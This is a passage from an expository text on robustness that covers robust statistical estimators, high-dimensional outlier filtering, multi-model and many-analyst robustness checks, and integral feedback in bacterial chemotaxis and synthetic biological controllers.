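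### Estimators that withstand bad data

The mean and the median (the middle value) of the readings 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 are both 10.0. If someone records the last reading as 100, the mean becomes 27.96 but the median stays at 10.0.

For normal data, the median's efficiency is about 64%, which means that the median of 100 readings is only about as precise as the mean of 64. An analyst can delete obvious bad readings and use the mean, but John Tukey showed in *A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions* (1960) that much subtler contamination can make a method that is best for normal data worse than an alternative. He compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. On normal data, the mean deviation needs about 14% more readings to match the precision of the standard deviation. Tukey then let a small fraction of the readings come from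 a normal distribution three times as wide. About two such readings in a thousand, which few analysts would notice, are enough to make the mean deviation more precise than the standard deviation.

Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992, turned this idea into a general theory. Peter Huber supposed that the data come from the distribution

F = (1 − ε)G + εH,

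where G is the distribution the method assumes, H is some other distribution, and ε is the contamination, the fraction of readings that come from H. The analyst knows G except for its centre, and does not know H. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. In the terms of a robustness claim, the range is every H that the theorem allows.

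Huber's estimator is an average with a cap on how far any reading can pull it. The estimate is the value t for which the readings' deviations from t, each capped in size at a limit c, add up to zero. With a limit of 0.2 and the faulty reading of 100, the estimate is 10.0, because the capped deviations are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A very large limit gives the mean, and a very small one gives the median. In practice, analysts set the limit to a multiple k of a robust measure of spread. With k = 1.345, the efficiency on clean normal data is 95%.

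Huber treated the problem as a game, as robust control does. The statistician picks an estimator, an opponent picks H, and the statistician wants the large-sample variance to be as small as possible after the opponent's best move. When G is normal and H can be any symmetric distribution, the statistician's best choice is the capped average. The opponent's best move makes the overall distribution normal in the middle with exponential tails, and the capped average is the maximum-likelihood estimator for that distribution. The best limit k depends on the amount of contamination. For 10% contamination, it is 1.14, and the worst-case variance is 1.49 times the variance of the mean on clean data. The same ratio is 1.94 for the median and unlimited for the mean.

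The symmetry condition is important, because lopsided contamination also shifts the estimate. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, accordingly separates Huber's results into one problem about variance and another about bias. The median is the best choice for limiting bias. If all the contamination lies above the centre of a standard normal distribution, the median moves to the point m where

(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2,

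with Φ(m) the share of the normal distribution below m. For 10% contamination, Φ(m) is 0.556 and m is about 0.14 standard deviations. No amount of data reduces this shift. With 100 readings it is about as large as the ordinary sampling error, and with 10,000 it is roughly ten times larger. Large datasets therefore make bias the main concern.

### Influence and breakdown

Frank Hampel, who worked on the subject from the 1960s, supplied two ways to describe an estimator's weaknesses. The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a single value x:

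IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε → 0,

where T is the estimator and δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x. It is a derivative, like the sensitivities that Khammash computed for his amplifier chip. For the mean it is x minus the true mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of a standard normal distribution it is about 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below. The average of its square is the estimator's large-sample variance for one reading. For the median that is 1.57, and 1/1.57 gives the efficiency of 64%.

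In *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, Huber (1972) called this function the influence curve and classed it among the heuristic tools for assessing estimates. That is fair, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes. It predicts that 10% contamination can move the median by 0.125, close to the true 0.14, but for 40% contamination it predicts 0.50 when the true figure is 0.97.

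The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. Among five readings, two bad ones cannot push the median outside the range of the good ones, but three can send it anywhere. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the sample grows. No estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a higher breakdown point than the median, because bad readings can be indistinguishable from good ones once they are in the majority.

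The table compares the three estimators for normal data with a standard deviation of 1. The figures for Huber's estimator apply when the analyst also uses a robust measure of spread.

| | Mean | Median | Huber, k = 1.345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency on clean data | 100% | 64% | 95% |
| Largest influence of a point | Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| Worst-case variance with 10% symmetric contamination (mean on clean data = 1) | Unlimited | 1.94 | 1.50 |
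| Breakdown point | 0 | 50% | 50% |

For a single measured quantity, an analyst can get strong protection against outliers by giving up the equivalent of about 5% of the data. But a high breakdown point only guarantees that the error stays finite, so the estimate can still be badly wrong. This becomes a serious problem when each observation contains many measurements.

### Why many dimensions are harder

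Suppose each observation is a list of 10,000 measurements, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates the centre by taking the median of each measurement separately. An opponent who corrupts 10% of the observations can shift every median by about 0.14. Together these shifts move the estimate 0.14 × √10,000, or about 14, from the true centre, even though the estimator's breakdown point is still 50%.

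Deleting observations that lie unusually far from the centre does not solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions a genuine observation typically lies about 100 from the centre, because 10,000 small deviations add up. The opponent can place every false observation one unit above the centre in each measurement, which also puts it at a distance of 100, so distance alone does not distinguish it from a genuine one. These false observations shift the mean by 10 and the separate medians even more, by 14.

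Tukey had proposed a better generalisation of the median, which in effect takes account of every direction in the data at once. Its error does not grow with the number of dimensions, but it is hard to compute. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that computing it is NP-hard in general, and that the shortcuts for approximating it become less accurate as dimensions are added. One exact alternative requires checking a number of directions that grows exponentially with the dimension. For decades, statisticians had no practical way to find the good estimates they knew existed.

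Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) found a way around this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published a related method with a slightly weaker bound. Both methods rely on how false observations affect the variance. False observations in random directions do little harm because their effects mostly cancel. To move the mean far, they have to lie in a similar direction, which increases the variance in that direction. If a fraction ε of the observations moves the mean by δ in some direction, those observations must lie on average at least δ/ε from the centre in that direction, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance.

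In the example, the false observations all lie 100 units out along one diagonal. The variance along that diagonal is about 901, whereas clean data would have a variance of 1. The filtering algorithm looks for such a direction:

1. Remove any observations that are impossibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is close to what clean data would show, return the mean and stop.
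4. Otherwise, measure how far each observation lies from the centre in that direction, and find a distance beyond which there are many more observations than a normal distribution allows.
5. Remove the observations beyond that distance and go back to step 2.

The algorithm usually throws away some genuine observations. The proof shows that these make up less than a third of the observations removed in each round, so the data become cleaner until the algorithm stops. The algorithm may also keep many false observations, as long as they are harmless to the mean.

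The guarantee covers a stronger opponent than Huber's. This one inspects the whole dataset and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything at all, a description that also fits someone who poisons a machine-learning model's training data. For normal data with known covariance, and with a number of observations of about d/ε² for d dimensions (ignoring constants and logarithms), the distance between the estimate and the true centre is, with high probability, at most

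Cε√log(1/ε),

where C is a constant that does not depend on d. For 10% contamination the part after C is about 0.15, compared with the error of 14 from separate medians.

Diakonikolas and Kane also describe the limits on further improvement. No method can bring the error below the order of ε, even with unlimited data, because an opponent can contaminate two normal distributions whose centres are about ε apart so that the results are identical. The extra factor √log(1/ε) arises because the stronger opponent can delete data. Removing the top tenth of a normal sample lowers its mean by about 0.2 standard deviations. Evidence suggests that no fast algorithm in a broad class can remove this factor. If the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded, the best possible error is of the order of √ε, which is considerably worse for small ε.

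Like the theorems of robust control, these results apply only to the assumed family. Estimating an unknown covariance as well as the mean takes about d²/ε² observations, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the contaminated fraction. In 10,000 dimensions with 10% contamination, that raises the requirement from about a million observations to about ten billion, ignoring constants.

The proven algorithm also needed changes before it worked in practice. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017), the same team reported that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. The team replaced these with thresholds tuned to remove roughly the expected fraction of the data. In simulations with 10% contamination and between 100 and 400 dimensions, the tuned filter was almost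 as accurate as the mean of the clean observations, while the errors of the ordinary mean, simple pruning and two other robust methods grew with the dimension. These results support the tuned version only against the kinds of contamination the team tried.

Later work has removed some practical obstacles. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a filter whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset. The method in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) achieves the same dependence on ε and does not need the amount of contamination as an input, provided that contamination is below about 28%.

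### When the outliers are the signal

A filter cannot distinguish errors from data that are correct but unusual. An earlier study of 1,387 Europeans had found that plotting the two main directions of variation in their genes roughly reproduces a map of Europe. In the 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues added false data points, which ruined the map, and their filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some of the real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey.

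Diakonikolas and colleagues reply that the dataset contained only four people from Turkey, so any robust method would reasonably treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample. This is a good defence if the goal is to find the pattern among the majority, but a poor one if the goal is to learn how genes vary across Europe, because the filter then removes relevant data. The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of the main population's centre, and the analyst has to decide whether that is what the study needs to estimate.

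Robust estimates make unusual observations easier to find. In the example of five readings that include 100, the bad reading inflates the ordinary standard deviation to about 40. It therefore lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, and a common rule that flags anything beyond two would miss it. No reading in a sample of five can lie further out than that. When spread is based on the median deviation, the same reading lies about 600 times that spread from the median. An analyst who sees this can check the instrument. The harm comes from deleting observations without examining or reporting them.

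### Findings that survive a change of model

An analyst can use a perfect estimator and still ask the wrong question of the data or build the wrong model. The problem was acute for population biologists, because their models leave out most of what happens in nature. In *The strategy of model building in population biology* (1966), Richard Levins proposed comparing several models that simplify in different ways, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

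The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea in 1981 to measurements, experiments and theories, and stressed that the different ways of reaching a result must be able to fail independently. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) describes the procedure more exactly. The investigator looks for a result that several models share, finds the structure that produces it in all of them, states the result as a conditional claim about that structure, and tests under what conditions the claim holds.

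Weisberg's example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model, with V prey and P predators,

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = bVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and a and b describe the effects of hunting. The numbers balance at V = m/b and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species at an extra rate q changes these to (m + q)/b and (r − q)/a, so the prey become more numerous and the predators scarcer. Real prey also run short of food. Adding this to the model puts an end to the perpetual cycles that the simple version predicts, but the pesticide still favours the prey. The cycles therefore depended on a simplification, whereas the effect of the pesticide comes from the way the two species are coupled.

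Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is no evidence about nature if all the models are false. Weisberg answers that robustness analysis identifies which assumptions produce a result, and that researchers have to observe a particular lake or field to learn whether those assumptions hold there. This seems right, and it means the method establishes less than Levins's slogan suggests. Biologists' structural claims about cells are similar in this respect.

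### Giving one dataset to many analysts

Statistical analysis also involves many choices that theory does not settle, such as which cases to exclude and which variables to control for. A 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues measured how much such choices affect results. The organisers gave 29 teams the same data on professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

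A single question may be unusually contentious, but *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) covers a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study on the original data, using whatever method they thought best. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

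Under the project's tolerance, stated in advance, two results counted as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05 in Cohen's d, an effect size that expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses within 0.05 of the original effect size | 34% |
| Reanalyses within 0.20 | 57% |
| Studies in which every reanalysis was within 0.05 | 5 of 95 |
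| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34 of 100 |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80 of 100 |

Reanalyses usually confirmed the direction of an effect but not its size, so whether these findings count as robust depends heavily on which of the two is being tested. All five reanalyses supported the claim in 34% of cases, compared with about 22% if each had an independent 74% chance of doing so. This suggests that some claims are solid and that most of the disagreement concerns the others.

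Lack of skill does not seem to explain the spread. Analysts who rated their expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result, and larger samples did not make a match more likely. All reanalysts agreed on nearly half of the experimental claims but on fewer than a third of the observational ones. A likely reason is that experiments leave analysts fewer choices. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses with large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured analyses with small ones, or both.

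The figures could be too high or too low for the whole literature. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not obtain and those whose original results failed to reproduce, so their sample is probably more robust than the literature. The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method, though some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts are too few to cover the range of reasonable choices.

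### When the analyses share a flaw

Agreement between analyses is weaker evidence if they all share the same weakness. In Aczel's project, all the reanalysts of a claim used the same dataset, so a biased sample or a bad questionnaire would have affected all their results. Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, makes a similar point about the packages of data and code that the World Bank and leading economics journals publish with their results. Even if another researcher reproduces an analysis perfectly, its conclusion may be unjustified because the data are flawed or the method does not suit the question.

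Suppose each of five analyses of a dataset has a 20% chance of supporting a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five support it is about 0.03%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the dataset has a flaw that would make every analysis support the claim, the chance that all five do so is at least 10%, and a hundred more analyses of the same data would not reduce it below that.

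The main reply is Wimsatt's requirement of independence, which means that researchers should vary the data and the measurements as well as the statistics. Aczel and colleagues suggest running several analyses on each new replication of a study. If one method supports the claim every time and another never does, the choice of method is systematically affecting the result, and theorists can try to explain why. Disagreement between analyses of a single dataset also shows that the result depends on the analyst's choices, even when all the analyses share some other fault.

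A single researcher can also run many analyses, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, warns that this lets researchers avoid defending any particular conclusion. He also warns that anyone can easily cast doubt on an inconvenient result by adding poor analyses until the results disagree. His review of multiverse analyses published in 2025 found tentative signs of the first problem, but his only evidence of the second is anecdotal and concerns Covid-19 precautions. He proposes judging a multiverse by the worst analysis it contains and treating a very large one as a sign of weakness. Researchers would then have to justify the range of analyses they include, not just report how many results agree.

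## Working out a robust design from experiments on cells

Engineers and statisticians can prove that a method they invented withstands a stated range of disturbances, while biologists start with a cell that already withstands them and try to find out how. One of the best-understood cases is chemotaxis in *Escherichia coli*, the way this bacterium swims towards food.

### The puzzle of exact adaptation

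*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a random new direction. Biocircuits' course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the cell is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends. The cell instead compares concentrations over time. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the source.

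If an experimenter adds aspartate evenly throughout the dish, the cells almost stop tumbling. Over the next several minutes, the tumbling returns to its earlier frequency, although the aspartate is still there. This return is called exact adaptation, and it works over a 100,000-fold range of background concentrations. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings would keep swimming straight and could not detect further improvement.

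Biochemists had identified the parts of the system by the 1990s. Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active and an inactive state, and active ones send the motors a chemical signal that makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes receptors less likely to be active. An enzyme called CheR slowly attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the groups. After attractant arrives, methyl groups build up, so activity recovers.

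That explains why activity recovers, but not why it recovers to exactly the old level. In earlier models, it did so because the modelers chose reaction rates at which the extra methyl groups cancelled the effect of the attractant at every concentration. Any deviation from those rates left the adaptation incomplete. Such exact rates seemed unlikely in real cells, because protein amounts vary considerably from one cell to the next.

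### A model that needs no tuning

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not depend on such luck. They made two main assumptions. CheR works at full capacity, so it adds methyl groups at a constant rate. This is plausible because there is only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. In the simplest version of the model, with M the number of methylated receptors and A the number of active ones,

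dM/dt = V_R − V_B A / (K + A),

where V_R and V_B are the maximum rates of CheR and CheB, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum rate. Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

A* = K V_R / (V_B − V_R),

provided that V_R is smaller than V_B. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so activity returns to the same value whatever the concentration is.

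The parameters affect a cell's resting activity but not how exactly the cell returns to it. If K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, the resting activity is 0.5. A cell with twice as much CheR has a resting activity of 2. After attractant arrives, it returns to 2 as exactly as the first cell returns to 0.5.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that CheB acts only on active receptors. Suppose that CheB also acted on inactive receptors, at a tenth of the speed, and that removal were proportional to the number of receptors. If CheR's rate is enough to balance removal from 100 active receptors, activity settles at (100 − 0.1M)/0.9, where M is the number of methylated receptors. If attractant raised M from 200 to 600, activity would settle at 44 instead of 89.

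Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model with several methylation sites, nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They generated 6,157 altered versions by changing the parameters at random. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. This result applies to most combinations of parameters, not to the worst one. The versions that failed departed from the assumptions, for instance because CheR was no longer slower than CheB. The time a cell took to adapt varied widely among the versions.

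The model also accounted for an older observation that genetically identical bacteria all adapt, even though they differ considerably in how often they tumble and how quickly they adapt, two quantities that vary together. Barkai and Leibler attributed these differences to CheR, which is so scarce (200 molecules per cell in their model) that its amount varies by chance alone. An observation already known when the model was built is a weak test of it, however, and they suggested a stronger test, which was changing the amounts of the enzymes and measuring the effect.

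### Varying the proteins in living cells

Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler published that experiment in 1999. They used bacteria that lacked the gene for CheR and supplied the gene on a small ring of DNA, with a switch that let them set how much CheR the cells made. They added a large dose of aspartate to some cells and plain buffer to others. A computer counted tumbles on video, following between 100 and 400 cells for ten seconds at each time point. They measured precision as the steady tumbling frequency without aspartate divided by the frequency after the cells adapted to it, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation.

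Raising CheR from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level cut the adaptation time from 23 minutes to about one minute and roughly tripled the steady tumbling frequency. Precision stayed at 1, within experimental error. Altering other proteins in the system gave similar results.

| Change to the cell | Steady tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
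| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ (an enzyme that switches off the tumbling signal) | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Six of the proteins at 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| CheB without its phosphorylation site | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |

A finely tuned mechanism should fail when CheB changes thirtyfold, so these results are strong evidence against the earlier models. Many researchers had also thought that adaptation was exact because of a loop in which active receptors speed up CheB by attaching a phosphate group to it, but the last row shows that cells without this loop still adapted. The remaining candidate is the feedback that Barkai and Leibler had proposed, in which CheB acts only on active receptors, although the experiment did not observe this directly.

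The measurements cannot show that adaptation is exact in the mathematical sense. Errors of 10% would be hard to detect in most of the altered strains, and the individual readings for CheR, which Biocircuits digitised from the published graph, range from about 0.82 to 1.16. The evidence is also weaker at the highest CheR levels. Alon and colleagues raised CheR to about 50 times normal, but by then the tumbling frequency had levelled off at about 0.75 per second, and errors are harder to see near the maximum. Adaptation may also be less exact for some attractants, since an earlier study with a different buffer had found less tumbling in the presence of serine, another amino acid.

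None of this matters much if a cell needs only approximate adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature and that near-perfect adaptation may serve a cell well enough. The data support the claim that a population's average tumbling frequency returns to within 10 or 15% of its starting point over large changes in protein levels.

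### Recognising integral feedback

Control engineers could identify the mechanism as one they already used. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, demonstrated that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, the method by which a thermostat removes a constant error. Near the resting activity, the equation for methylation becomes

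dM/dt ≈ −g(A − A*),

where g is a positive constant. Methylation therefore changes in proportion to the current error, which makes the number of methyl groups a running total of past errors. The cell stores the integral on its receptors.

This works because CheR is saturated. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes a similar general recipe, in which the output drives the production of a molecule and a saturated enzyme removes it at a constant rate, regardless of the amount present. In chemotaxis the roles are reversed, as CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate and the output drives their removal. If either rate also depended on the stored amount, that amount would drift back towards a preferred level and the record of past errors would fade.

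Yi and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form. Csete and Doyle give the intuition. An hour after the attractant arrives, the receptors are as active as they were before, but more methylated, because something has to cancel the attractant's effect. Since their activity is unchanged, only a record of past activity can hold methylation at its new level.

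If that is right, a biologist who sees a quantity return exactly to its old value despite a lasting disturbance can look for an integrator. Khammash lists the response of yeast to osmotic stress and the control of calcium in the blood as other examples. When a cow starts to give milk, it loses calcium much faster, and the loss continues for months. Parathyroid hormone responds directly to the shortage. It also makes the kidneys produce the active form of vitamin D, which increases the uptake of calcium from food, and the slow build-up of the vitamin can act as the running total.

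However, "in some form" covers more than one would expect. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* is another bacterium with a chemotaxis system, and *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a study of it, points out that some systems adapt through an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the input both raises the output and, by a slower route, lowers it. A simple example with input u, slow variable x and output y is

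dx/dt = u − x and dy/dt = u − xy.

At steady state x equals u, so y equals 1 for every input. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d(x − y)/dt = x(y − 1), so x − y accumulates the error in y, weighted by x. The mathematical claim therefore still holds, even though the circuit has no feedback from the output.

The difference between feedback and feed-forward matters when something disturbs the output itself. If y in the feed-forward circuit also decays at a rate of 1, it settles at u/(u + 1), which is 0.5 when u is 1 and 0.91 when u is 10. A circuit with integral feedback could correct for the extra decay. Changing the rate constants, as Alon and colleagues did in bacteria, would not distinguish the two circuits, because the feed-forward circuit would still return exactly to its resting output, even though the resting output would shift. The case for feedback in chemotaxis therefore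 depends on what biochemists know about CheR and CheB as well as on the exact return.

### Building a controller to test the idea

Another test is to add an integral feedback loop to a cell that lacks one. If integral feedback is enough to produce exact adaptation in the crowded, noisy interior of a cell, the chosen quantity should then adapt.

Corentin Briat, Ankit Gupta and Khammash worked out a design in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (2014), which appeared in a journal in 2016. It uses two controller molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, that bind to each other and so put each other out of action. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ, and makes Z₂ at a rate θx, where x is the amount of the protein to be controlled. Z₁ in turn stimulates production of that protein. If η sets how readily the two bind, their amounts change as follows:

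dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂ and dz₂/dt = θx − ηz₁z₂.

Binding removes one molecule of each kind, so it cancels out of the difference between them:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx.

The difference is an integral of the error. If the system settles, the right-hand side must be zero, so x must settle at μ/θ. With μ = 10 and θ = 2, x settles at 5.

Suppose the cell makes the protein at a rate equal to z₁ and breaks it down at a rate γx, with η = 1. When γ is 1, the system settles at z₁ = 5, z₂ = 2 and x = 5. If a new enzyme doubles γ, the protein level falls at first. The cell then makes less Z₂, so more Z₁ remains, and the system settles at z₁ = 10 and z₂ = 1, with x back at 5. If z₁ had stayed at 5, x would have fallen to 2.5. The final value of x does not depend on γ or η, and the engineer can choose it by setting the ratio μ/θ.

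The design needs two molecules that bind tightly to each other. The biologist Adam Arkin noticed that bacteria already have them. A sigma factor is a protein that switches on certain genes, and its anti-sigma factor binds to it and stops it from working. Khammash's laboratory used such a pair to build the controller in *E. coli*. *A synthetic integral feedback controller for robust tunable regulation in bacteria* describes it as the first engineered integral feedback system in a living cell. The controller and its test circuit used seven genes and three chemicals to adjust them. The experimenters could set a protein's level, and the controller kept it there when they introduced a disturbance that degraded the protein.

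Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, gave a fuller account and used the controller to regulate the growth rate of *E. coli*. They also proved that only one basic topology, the antithetic one, achieves robust perfect adaptation in arbitrary networks with random fluctuations. Molecules in a cell are few enough for chance to matter, so a controller that adapts perfectly in a model without randomness may fail in a real cell. Their proof covers the average over many cells and the average over time in one cell, but the controlled quantity can still fluctuate within each cell.

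Building the controller also exposed a problem that the equations above leave out. Cells grow and divide, which dilutes everything inside them, including the controller molecules. If dilution removes both kinds at a rate δ, the equation for the difference gains a term:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx − δ(z₁ − z₂).

The integrator now leaks. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the cell needs a difference of 10 between the two molecules to counter some disturbance. The protein then settles at (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 instead of 5. The size of the error depends on the disturbance, so the adaptation is no longer perfect. Yili Qian and Domitilla Del Vecchio proposed making the controller's reactions much faster than dilution. In this example, the protein can be moved to (100 − 1)/20 = 4.95, but the cell has to produce both controller molecules ten times as fast.

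A controller that achieves an exact return can still overshoot or oscillate on the way, so industrial controllers usually combine integral feedback with responses to the present error and to its rate of change. Filo, Kumar and Khammash (2022), in *A hierarchy of biomolecular proportional-integral-derivative feedback controllers for robust perfect adaptation*, proposed molecular circuits that do the same, ranging from simple ones to more complicated ones that perform better. In the same year, Timothy Frei and colleagues built a controller in human cells that combines integral feedback with a response to the present error, using a messenger RNA and a complementary RNA as the pair that cancel each other.

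These constructions show that integral feedback can hold a protein's level steady in a living cell. They are not evidence that any particular natural circuit uses the antithetic design. Chemotaxis does not need it, because it stores its running total on receptors.

### Reverse engineering and forward design compared

The two projects involve the same mathematics, but the people doing them know different things at the start.

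| Step | Forward design, as in the antithetic controller | Reverse engineering, as in chemotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the target | The engineer chooses it | The biologist infers it from what stays steady and what harms the cell when it changes |
| Knowing the range of disturbances | The specification lists it | The biologist estimates it from the organism's habitat and history |
| Finding the mechanism | Any mechanism that meets the specification will do | Only the mechanism in the cell will do |
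| Judging success | The system stays within tolerance over the stated range | The model correctly predicts new experiments for which rival models fail |

It is easy to choose the wrong target. Reeves and Fraser (2009), in *Biological Systems from an Engineer's Point of View*, advise biologists to begin by asking what a system's performance objectives are, because a system cannot be insensitive to everything. In their example, to keep a car's speed steady, cruise control has to adjust the throttle strongly when the speed changes. Someone who mistook the throttle for the target would conclude that the system was extremely fragile.

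Alon and colleagues had some evidence that *E. coli* needs precise adaptation, the robust property, more than it needs a normal tumbling frequency. Mutants that adapt only partially are very poor at finding food, even when their usual tumbling frequency is close to normal. Mutants that tumble at an unusual frequency but adapt normally find food about as well as ordinary cells.

The range is even harder to establish, because the conditions that shaped a bacterium may no longer exist. Alon and colleagues chose the range they tested, and a 50-fold excess of CheR is probably far more than a cell ever encounters. Robustness to that excess is good evidence about the mechanism, but it does not imply that evolution favoured robustness on that scale.

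Reeves and Fraser describe how robustness can help researchers find the mechanism. Early models of how embryos form stripes and other patterns were as simple as possible, and many of them produced convincing patterns, but only for narrow ranges of their parameters. Real embryos tolerate more variation than that, so a modeller who requires the pattern to survive realistic variation can discard those models without a new experiment, much as Barkai and Leibler discarded finely tuned adaptation. The requirement rules out some models but can leave more than one, as the feed-forward circuit shows.

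### Do evolution and engineering converge?

Csete and Doyle argue that engineers and evolution arrive at the same solutions when they face the same problems. They call this convergent evolution, the biologists' term for unrelated organisms developing similar features, such as wings in birds and bats.

Their first example is flight. A flyer's lift has to equal its weight W, and lift is proportional to wing area times speed squared. If flyers have similar shapes and materials, wing area grows as W^(2/3), so speed squared grows as W^(1/3) and the best cruising speed grows as W^(1/6). A flyer a million times heavier should cruise ten times as fast. This rule roughly fits fruit flies, birds and the Boeing 747, which span about twelve orders of magnitude in mass.

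Csete and Doyle use this success to show how much such rules leave out. A Boeing 777 has about 150,000 subsystem modules, including roughly 1,000 computers. If someone removed nearly all of these modules and put the rest of the plane in a wind tunnel, it would have about the same lift, mass and cruising speed as before. An investigator who saw only the wind tunnel tests would conclude that the missing parts did nothing. Their use would become clear in real flight, with turbulence, changing loads and equipment failures.

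Csete and Doyle suggest that biologists are often in this investigator's position. *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, and at the time fewer than 300 were classified as essential in the laboratory, where cells have warmth, plentiful food and no competitors. They think most of the remaining genes probably belong to control systems that keep the organism alive outside the laboratory.

This explanation could be given for any part that appears useless, so it has to be tested by looking for conditions in which the part matters. When yeast grows in a rich medium, deleting a gene has no obvious effect in about 80% of cases. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues measured the growth of the deletion strains under more than a thousand chemical and environmental stresses, and found a measurable effect for 97% of the genes. This strongly supports the wind-tunnel argument, although a gene that affects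 growth under stress is not necessarily part of a control system.

The broader thesis is more convincing for some similarities than for others. Csete and Doyle distinguish laws, which every design must obey, from protocols, which are shared rules that let parts work together. The rule that the studs on one Lego brick fit into the underside of another is a protocol, and they suggest that the genetic machinery that turns DNA into protein is one too. They add a third category, historical accidents, and regard telling the three apart as a key research problem.

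Where a law applies, convergence between biology and engineering is almost unavoidable. Any system, biological or engineered, that returns exactly to its old state after a lasting disturbance must contain an integrator in some form. Chemotaxis is a good example because bacteria evolved without engineering design, yet their biochemistry turned out to have a feature that engineering theory predicted. Protocols are weaker evidence of convergence. Many different rules could let parts fit together, so the presence of modules and interfaces in both cells and aircraft is weak evidence that the arrangements are similar in detail. Csete and Doyle also chose their examples to illustrate the thesis. A fair test would start with a sample of biological systems selected for some other reason and count how many use the solution an engineer would have predicted.

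### Robust outputs hide their parameters

Robustness makes a system's design harder to infer from observation. If an output hardly changes when a parameter changes, measuring the output reveals little about the parameter. Khammash mentions this difficulty at the end of his comparison of an amplifier with a gene that represses itself.

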